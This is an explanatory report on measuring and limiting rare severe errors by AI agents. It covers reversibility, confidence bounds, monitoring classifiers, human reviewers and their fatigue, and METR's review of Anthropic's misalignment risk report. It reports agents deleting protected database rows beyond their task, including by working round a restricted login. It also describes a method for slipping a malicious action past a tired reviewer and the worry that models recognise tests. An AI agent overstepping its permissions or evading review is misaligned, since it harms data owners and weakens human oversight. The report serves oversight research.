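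In the second part, AI agents carried out tasks such as freeing disk space or clearing old test data, in 9,468 trials on nine database systems. The table covers the four main models and the core tasks, with about 432 trials per system and setup. A trial counts as a loss if the agent destroyed or altered protected rows that it had no reason to touch for the task.

| System | Loss before any undo | Permanent loss | Permanent loss with a restricted login |
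|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 5.1% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 6.9% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | 15.5% | – |

Agents destroyed protected rows in Cassandra about as often as in PostgreSQL, but none of the 432 trials ended in permanent loss. Cassandra automatically saves a copy before it deletes or empties a table, and those copies restored everything. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes by default, so whether the same command causes permanent loss depends on how soon someone notices.

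The table overstates how much the restricted login helped. In more than half of the trials with permanent loss under the default setup, the agent had destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table. Counting only original rows, the restricted login hardly changed the loss in PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch or ClickHouse, because it still allowed ordinary deletions. In the disk-space task, agents that weren't allowed to delete or empty a table deleted its rows instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

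The percentages deserve little weight. The agents ran on six small open models, and for three of the nine systems they completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks. Permanent loss under the default setup varied as much between models (3.0% to 16.8%) as between databases. The researchers' setup also affected the results. MySQL normally keeps a log that can help rebuild lost data, but the researchers loaded the data with this log off and cleared the log before each trial. In Valkey, they put the live data where every connection starts, so some commands meant to wipe test data wiped the live data. They added the recovery test for Cassandra and ClickHouse after seeing the first results, and ran it seconds after each mistake.

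Four of the seven registered hypotheses failed, including the prediction that scripted mistakes would often cause different permanent losses in different databases. Two of the other three succeeded largely because of how the researchers designed the comparison. The study is much better evidence of how a loss becomes permanent than of how often agents cause one.

### How undo changes an action's class

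If recovery determines how much harm a mistake does, a firm could classify actions by whether it can undo them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, from no effect to irreversible. An action counts as fully restorable only if:

- someone or something has saved the complete earlier state
- the agent already has permission to put it back
- nobody outside has seen or acted on the change

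An agent can move an edit to a private file into a milder class by saving a copy of the file first, because the edit can then be undone. If the save fails, the edit returns to the stricter class. Sending the file to a customer is irreversible even if the agent can delete the message afterwards.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools this way. Many tools come with labels from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these labels would put 118 of the 481 comparable tools in a different class. The researchers' own labels are drafts. When one researcher reviewed 148 tools with an AI model's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels, and 67 of the others were stricter. Much of the disagreement was about context, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change.

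Their experiments show that a tool's name isn't enough to tell whether an action can be undone. Closing a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple text box was reversible in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. Undoing a mistake can also cause damage. When an agent changed one paragraph of a file and a colleague then changed another, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. Merging the versions preserved that work, but only if the two edits didn't overlap.

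An action's danger also depends on what the agent did earlier. An outgoing web request may be harmless by itself but leak data if the agent has just read customer records. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that accounts for this. Once the agent has read something, the rule treats any action that can send data out as irreversible, unless the firm trusts the destination. They applied it to recordings of earlier runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have paused all 29 attacks for approval, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval before every change. It added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The whole improvement came from treating web page requests as a possible way to leak data, so it may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

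Before each action, software can also look for a way to undo it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that searches for a series of steps to reverse the proposed action, given the current state of the records. It scores the series by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8 out of 1. For instance, a booking that the customer could cancel for a fee gets a partial score.

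The gate improved the agents' task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline bookings, four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher with the gate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model that had the highest airline score without the gate scored 0.12 lower with it on airline tasks and 0.21 lower on retail tasks. Task scores don't measure prevented harm, so the gate may still have been worthwhile. But customers often want actions that can't be undone, and a gate that refuses all of them makes a capable agent less useful.

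A firm can include the reliability of its backups in the loss from each error:

loss per error = chance that the restore fails × permanent loss + chance that it works × cost of restoring

Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of its deletions wrong, and each wrong deletion costs the firm 5,000 units if it is permanent and 20 if someone restores the data.

| Chance that a restore works | Loss per wrong deletion | Loss prevented per review |
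|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 | 25 |
| 90% | 518 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 70 | 0.35 |

Reviewing a correctable outside action prevents 0.4 units. Deletions therefore rank slightly below correctable actions for review if restores work 99% of the time, but well above them if restores work 90% of the time. The delete command is the same in every row, so the firm can't determine which row applies from a list of dangerous commands. It also has to know what the agent's login can reach and how long deleted records remain recoverable, and test how often its restores work.

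## Whether rare severe failures can be measured

Critics of tail constraints object that nobody can verify that an agent meets one. A firm can't let its agent make irreversible errors just to measure how often they happen. If an agent makes a severe error once in several hundred days, its record will look clean for most of that time whether or not it is within the limit. The objection is mostly right about a single firm's own records. Replies to it depend on assumptions, some much easier to check than others.

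### What a clean record shows

Suppose each action has the same chance p of a severe error, independently of the others. The chance that n actions in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find how large p could still be after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

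p ≈ 3 / n

If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, after 300 payments without an error, the error rate is below about 1% with the same confidence, but it could easily be 0.5%.

The second version of the hypothetical agent takes 80 irreversible actions a day and gets 0.005% of them wrong. It takes 29,200 such actions a year, so its error rate on them would have to be below 0.00036% to keep the yearly chance of a severe error below 10%.

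| What the firm wants to show | Clean irreversible actions needed | Time at 80 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 0.5% | 600 | 8 days |
| Error rate below 0.005% | 60,000 | 750 days |
| Yearly chance of a severe error below 10% | 830,000 | 28 years |

Even a good agent may fail such a test. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.005% has only a 5% chance of completing 60,000 actions without an error. For a 75% chance, it would need an error rate about ten times lower. A single error during the test raises the number of actions needed to about 95,000.

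The rule also assumes that someone recognises every error. If a grader detects only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). The language model that graded transcripts for *Claw-Eval* missed 12 of 27 safety violations. With the same miss rate, the firm would need 108,000 actions with no detected errors, which would take nearly four years.

An agent's developer can collect data faster by pooling many customers' records. A thousand firms like this one would produce 830,000 irreversible actions in about ten days. But pooled records describe the average firm, and a firm that runs tests on its live database may face a far higher risk. The developer would also need every firm to report its errors, and incident collections suggest that many errors never become public.

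Weighting errors by consequence requires the same error rates to calculate expected loss, so the difficulty of measuring them affects that approach too. It matters less there, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten often leaves the order of reviews unchanged. With a fixed limit, the same mistake could mean that an agent is well over the limit without the firm knowing.

### Why testing can't certify very reliable software

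In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aircraft software that may have at most a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit fails once in 10 billion hours on average. A tester would wait an average of more than a million years for a failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies at once.

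Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the bugs developers have already fixed. In an experiment they cite, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

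The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that an experiment can expose this problem only in fairly unreliable software. In very reliable software, joint failures would be too rare to observe, so nobody could show that the versions were independent.

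Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered evidence from testing, models of how reliability improves, models of a system's structure and good engineering practice. Combining these supports a stronger claim than any one of them would, but still not enough to establish ultra-high reliability.

Certifiers therefore look mainly at how developers built the software, including its written requirements, design reviews and tests. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, which defines the safety integrity levels, recommends statistical testing but says it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability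 that way.

Inspecting the development process works less well for a language model. Developers train the model on data, so an inspector has no specification of its behaviour to check line by line. Inspection still suits the ordinary software around the model, such as the program that enforces its permissions.

Most firms don't need an airliner's level of reliability, though. A 10% yearly chance of a severe error is about one error in 83,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least some meaningful cases, and that companies that only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

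Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a system receives only one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for the one-in-a-billion requirement. An agent that takes 80 irreversible actions a day is slow in this sense. The firm could run hundreds of simulated copies and collect 60,000 actions in a few days. But someone would have to judge whether each action was right, which would take one person about six months at a minute per action. The simulated tasks would also have to resemble the real ones, including the unusual tasks that cause the worst errors.

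### Nine misses in 52 cases

Measuring how often a check misses dangerous actions is easier than measuring how often an agent attempts them, but it still requires a large enough sample of dangerous actions. In March 2026 Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's test, or about nine of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

At a 17% miss rate, missed irreversible errors gave the first version of the agent an expected loss of 340 units a day, but uncertainty in that rate means the loss could be as low as 180 or as high as 600. Reducing the margin of error to three percentage points would take about 600 real cases. These are slow to collect because, as Anthropic explains, the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label it.

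The 52 cases may also be unrepresentative, because they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed couldn't enter the test set, and a classifier may be most likely to miss those. A larger sample collected in the same way would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct this problem.

### Estimating a tail average

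A limit on CVaR, the average loss over the worst share of cases, is especially hard to verify because few observations fall in that share. At a 99% confidence level, a 1,000-day record provides only ten days for the estimate.

The second version of the agent has a severe error on about 0.4% of days, and the true 99% CVaR of its irreversible actions is 2,000 units a day. If the firm estimates this CVaR from 250 days of records, the worst 1% is 2.5 days, so a record with one loss of 5,000 gives an estimate of 5,000/2.5 = 2,000.

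| Days with a severe error in the record | Chance of such a record | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 2,000 |
| 2 | 18% | 4,000 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 5,000 |

If the CVaR limit were 3,000, the agent's true CVaR would be within it, but the estimate from about one record in four would be above it. An agent with twice the error rate would have a true CVaR of about 4,000, but the estimates from 41% of its records would be below the limit.

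In this example every severe error causes the same loss. Real losses vary, and in a heavy-tailed distribution the largest ones dominate the total. Suppose a loss ten times larger is about 30 times rarer. With 1,000 recorded losses, CVaR is estimated as the average of the ten largest, and the single largest accounts for about two-fifths of their expected total. In most records of that length, the largest loss is smaller than its expected value, so the estimate of CVaR is usually too low. A firm whose record contains an unusually large loss will get a much higher estimate, although the underlying risk is the same. If a loss ten times larger were only ten times rarer, the true average would be infinite, and the estimate would tend to keep rising as the firm collected more data.

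### Forecasting from the highest risks in a test

Testers can learn more from a test that finds no failures by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given request produces the harmful behaviour. A model that refuses a request every time a tester tries it may still have a one in 10,000 chance of complying.

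Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each request in a test set, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
3. Extend the line to find the highest probability to expect in a much larger set of requests.

The line means that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of causing harm, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Shrinking it by a third for each of the next two tenfold increases gives about −1.8, so the forecast probability for the riskiest request in 100,000 is about 1.7%.

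Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using older Claude models. When they forecast the highest risk among 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider set of test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

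They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how many would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, and an agent might not act on the answer it picks.

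From forecasts like these, a developer could learn that a test of 1,000 tasks without a severe failure is no reason to expect a year without one. But the method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that distribution can change as attackers adapt and users find new uses. Each forecast also relies on ten scores, so a different test set can give quite a different result. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, so forecasts for larger deployments would go beyond the range they checked.

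The method is also harder to apply to agents. In most of the experiments, the researchers read the chance of one specific harmful answer directly from the model's output probabilities. An agent can do harm in many ways over dozens of steps, so a firm would have to run each task many times and count the failures. With 500 runs per task, it would probably see no failures on a task with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster.

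### Planted errors and near misses

A firm can test the gate that should stop severe errors before its agent makes one. It can plant errors, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, and count how many get through.

Planting errors shortens the wait considerably. Suppose the agent completes 6,000 irreversible actions without an error, which takes 75 days and puts its error rate below 0.05%. The firm then plants 300 wrong actions and the gate stops them all, so the miss rate is below 1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives a chance of at most 0.0005% per action that an error occurs and gets past the gate, or about 14% a year. Each bound has 95% confidence, but either could be wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%. Without planted errors, the firm would need about 20 years of clean records for the same bound.

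The calculation is valid only if planted errors are as hard to detect as real ones. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks, with a confidence interval of about 4% to 7%. That interval is much narrower than the one for real overeager actions, and the two don't overlap. The miss rates probably differ partly because data leaks and overeager actions are different problems. Still, anyone who used the synthetic result as the miss rate for everyday work would have been confident in a figure that was too low.

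In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written separately tended to fail on the same inputs. An agent and its checker may likewise misread the same ambiguous request, particularly if they use similar models. Deliberately planted errors won't test for this, because the person who plants them knows they are wrong. Copies of the agent's own past mistakes would make better test cases.

Wrong actions that a gate stops can be counted as near misses, which build up faster than accidents. Suppose a gate stops 36 wrong irreversible actions in a year, and tests with planted errors put its miss rate at 10%. The agent then probably attempted about 40, and about four got through. This estimate assumes that the errors that got through resemble the ones the gate stopped. A fall in near misses is ambiguous, because the agent may be making fewer errors or the gate may be missing more of them.

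### Limits that need no error rate

Fixed limits can avoid much of the measurement problem, because a restricted login or a daily cap on unapproved payments works however often the agent is wrong. A firm can verify both with ordinary software tests, for example by trying a forbidden payment and checking that the bank's system refuses it. The result doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so a few tests of each route the agent could take are better evidence that the limit holds than a long record without failures.

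This assumes that the firm has found every route to a severe failure. No statistic would have shown that the access token at PocketOS could delete data. But a firm can finish searching for such tokens, whereas showing that an agent would never misuse one could take decades.

These limits also have drawbacks. Anthropic describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, as safe but laborious to maintain. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. The firm still needs either an error rate or a cap on the damage for the payments and messages that the agent's work requires.

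### When the model changes

Calculations from past records assume that the agent stays the same. If its developer replaces the model every 90 days, each model takes only 7,200 irreversible actions. An error-free record of that length shows only that the error rate is below 0.042%, about eight times the 0.005% limit. The firm could run agents for ten years without an error and never have enough evidence that any one model meets the limit.

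An earlier model's record still has some value, since the new model may share much of its training, but there is no agreed way to decide how much weight to give the record. New tools, wider permissions or a different kind of task can also make it out of date. The firm can replay past tasks and planted errors on each new version, which would catch some changes for the worse, but not kinds of failure the firm has never seen. Restricted logins and payment caps still work on a new model, unless it is capable enough to find a way round them.

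Evaluators use operating records as one kind of evidence among several. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. A few weeks without incidents is good evidence against frequent, visible harm, but much weaker evidence against harm that is rare or hidden.

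### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Rare severe failures are hardest to measure for developers of the most capable models, because the outcomes they most want to rule out have never happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was low. It states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For instance, it calls unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely", partly because of experience with earlier Anthropic models. The report lists limitations, including that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make that experience a weaker guide, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

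In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

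These positions are consistent. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% chance that the risk is high, and an assessment gives a "low risk" result 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it also gives that result 80% of the time when the risk is high, a "low risk" result lowers the evaluator's estimate only from 10% to 8.6%. If it gave that result just 5% of the time when the risk is high, the estimate would fall to 0.6%. These invented figures show why it matters so much whether a method would detect danger. Jurkovic and colleagues could still think the risk was low on other grounds, such as the models' limited capabilities, but that reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

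Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A month earlier, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) had made a broader version of the same complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests.

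More access to private data doesn't necessarily remove the uncertainty. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risks from AI that speeds up AI research, with extensive private data shared by Anthropic. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

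## Whether reviewers catch rare dangerous actions, and what more checking costs

In most of the examples so far, reviewers catch every error or miss one in ten. In recent experiments, people asked to approve an agent's actions missed a far larger share. If those results hold in ordinary workplaces, requiring a person to approve every severe action protects much less than it seems to.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

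Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier with human approval. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. The classifier judged the same commands.

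| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

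The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If the testers and the classifier missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, so a human check after the classifier adds less than one would expect from their separate catch rates.

The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes couldn't harm their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk, or an accountant whose job is to approve payments, may read more carefully. But people who know someone is evaluating them may also take more care than usual. Anthropic, which sells the classifier, doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% is a difference between people who saw it early and people who saw it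 late.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. These rates don't apply to ordinary sessions, because the sample contains only flagged ones. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the classifier.

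### From catch rates to a yearly limit

The second version of the hypothetical agent takes 80 irreversible actions a day and gets 0.005% of them wrong, which is 1.46 severe errors a year. If a check sees all 80 actions and catches a share c of the errors, the chance of at least one severe error in a year is:

chance = 1 − e^(−1.46 × (1 − c))

| Who checks the 80 actions | Share of errors caught | Yearly chance of a severe error |
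|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 77% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 75% |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | 72% |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 70% |
| Classifier | 89% | 15% |
| Classifier and testers together | 89.6% | 14% |

If the firm's reviewers did no better than the testers, having them approve every irreversible action by hand would hardly reduce the risk. The classifier reduces it a great deal by catching 89% of errors, but a 10% limit would require catching about 93%, and adding a human reviewer would raise the rate only to 89.6%. To reach 93%, the reviewer would have to catch just over a third of the errors the classifier missed, while the testers caught 5% of them.

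The firm could instead reduce the number of actions that need a check. If 30 of the 80 irreversible actions a day are deletions, and a delay makes them reliably recoverable, 50 remain. With the classifier catching 89% of dangerous actions, the yearly chance of a severe outcome would then be just under 10%, which meets the limit without human approval.

The calculation assumes that the classifier catches wrong payments as reliably as clearly dangerous shell commands. The classifier probably doesn't, since it missed 17% of real overeager actions in Anthropic's March test. At that miss rate, the yearly chance with 80 actions would be 22%.

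### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a baggage scan. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target appeared. People missed 7% of targets when they appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

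Experts also miss more targets when the targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers when cancers were as rare as in a clinic, and 12% of the same cancers when they were common. The effect may be even stronger for extremely rare targets. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

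Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people remain about equally good at telling them from harmless items, but they want more evidence before reporting one. This shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, though it was larger in smaller studies, which may indicate publication bias. It was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. A reviewer who approves hundreds of actions and sees nothing go wrong gets similar feedback, which may push them further towards approval.

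Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that many of the misses are instead hasty responses, which people can correct if given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attribute most misses to drifting attention. If haste is the main problem, a firm could hold each approved payment for a few minutes so that the reviewer can withdraw the approval. This delay would help much less if the reviewer never took in the payment's details.

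The hypothetical agent's reviewer would see one wrong irreversible action in 20,000, or about one every 250 days. The targets in nearly all of these studies are far more common, and searching a picture is different from reading a payment request, so the studies' miss rates don't apply directly. But even if the reviewer missed only 30% of the errors, there would be a 35% chance each year of a severe one getting through.

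Rarity probably doesn't fully explain Anthropic's result. The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, whereas Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets that appeared once in 100 trials. People in search experiments know what they are looking for, but nobody had told the testers to look for dangerous commands. Telling reviewers exactly what to look for might therefore help a lot, although Anthropic's experiment didn't test this.

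### When more review makes a tired reviewer worse

If reviewers tire, sending them more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 agent actions, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or blocking. An AI model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfect up to a set capacity and then got steadily worse:

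reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity)

| Reviews before fatigue starts | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing fewer actions was safer in every case, but Turan notes that this is a modelling result that follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The miss rates are also high partly because the actions were chosen to be hard for the AI model.

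Under the same model, an attacker could get a malicious action past a gate by surrounding it with harmless ones until the reviewer is too tired to notice it. When the gate sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the gate sent only 26%, the attack did not work until the attacker added about 100.

Anthropic's data support the idea that reviewers catch a smaller share of dangerous actions as they tire, but not Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer catches them all. The testers in Anthropic's data caught about 17% even early in a session. If fresh reviewers miss that many, most of the problem exists before fatigue begins, and reducing their workload can't solve it.

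Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had three AI personas label the same 125 actions, and their labels agreed only moderately. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but a firm should decide which actions it wants them to refuse before it measures how often they refuse them.

### AI supervisors before irreversible actions

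Software doesn't tire, but it also has to intervene at the right moment. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested this in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where AI agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. The test worked as follows:

1. A supervising model saw the run so far and each irreversible action before it happened.
2. It could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with a different one. It didn't know whether the run would succeed.
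3. The researchers restored the simulation to that point, made the supervisor's change and let the agent continue five times.
4. They did the same with the agent's original action and subtracted that success rate, so the supervisor got no credit for runs that would have recovered anyway.

The 87 runs included 62 that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success.

| Supervisor | Gain in success on failing runs (percentage points) | Interventions on successful runs |
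|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 of 25 |

Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, yet about half of those runs still failed even with the best supervisor. This suggests that a supervisor can recognise that something is wrong without being able to choose a correction that works.

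GPT-6.1 Sol is the clearest example of this. Its correction raised the success rate by 45.2 points when Canale and Soulis showed it a complete run and told it that the run had failed, but by 30.6 points when it supervised live. During live supervision, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document, and the agent could then repeat its mistake. A firm therefore shouldn't choose a supervising model by how well it explains past incidents.

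Most of the runs failed, so the results provide little evidence about rare events. They also measure whether the agent completed the task correctly, not how much harm the supervisor prevented. Stopping a wrong refund is easier for a gate than correcting the whole task.

### Whether fewer requests get more attention

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its permission requests. This gap doesn't show that users would catch more dangerous actions if they got fewer requests. People may think harder about a few important decisions than about many small ones, but users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and most permission requests deserve approval because they are for safe, routine commands.

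Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this more directly by having 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

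The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those asked about every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and participants approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Fewer requests didn't make people more careful here. The three designs also differed in other ways, and seven of the 18 actions were unwanted, a far higher share than a firm would see.

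The information in a request may matter more than the number of requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer has to know what is in the file to spot the problem.

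They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

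Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising that information around the action's consequence may have helped further, but the difference from showing the full log was within the margin of error. Salerno and colleagues similarly suggest that permission prompts show whether the user can undo the action.

Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe. They would probably do worse if only one request in 20,000 were unsafe.

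Seeing an agent fail also seems to make reviewers more attentive, though perhaps only briefly. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. They resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught 12 of 24 defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, and overall the programmers caught no more hidden defects after seeing a visible failure than before.

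A firm can also have a person review only the irreversible actions that the fast stage of Anthropic's classifier flags. Dangerous actions would still be very rare, rising from one in 20,000 of the reviewer's requests to about one in 1,800. If the reviewer approved flagged actions as readily as the testers approved dangerous commands, the classifier and reviewer together would catch only about 13% of errors. This approach is therefore safe only if the reviewer refuses flagged actions unless they have a specific reason to approve them.

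### What strict gates cost

Better review takes longer. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study, 80 approvals a day would take 22 minutes with a short description and 44 with the consequence display. Participants also found the displays with more information considerably more demanding. An agent that needs approval at night may have to wait until morning, which removes much of the benefit of letting it work unattended for hours.

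Strict reviewers also block harmless work. With the consequence display, reviewers refused 14% of safe requests. At that rate, they would block about 11 of the agent's safe irreversible actions a day. Reviewers who expect danger to be rare would probably refuse fewer, but they would also miss more errors.

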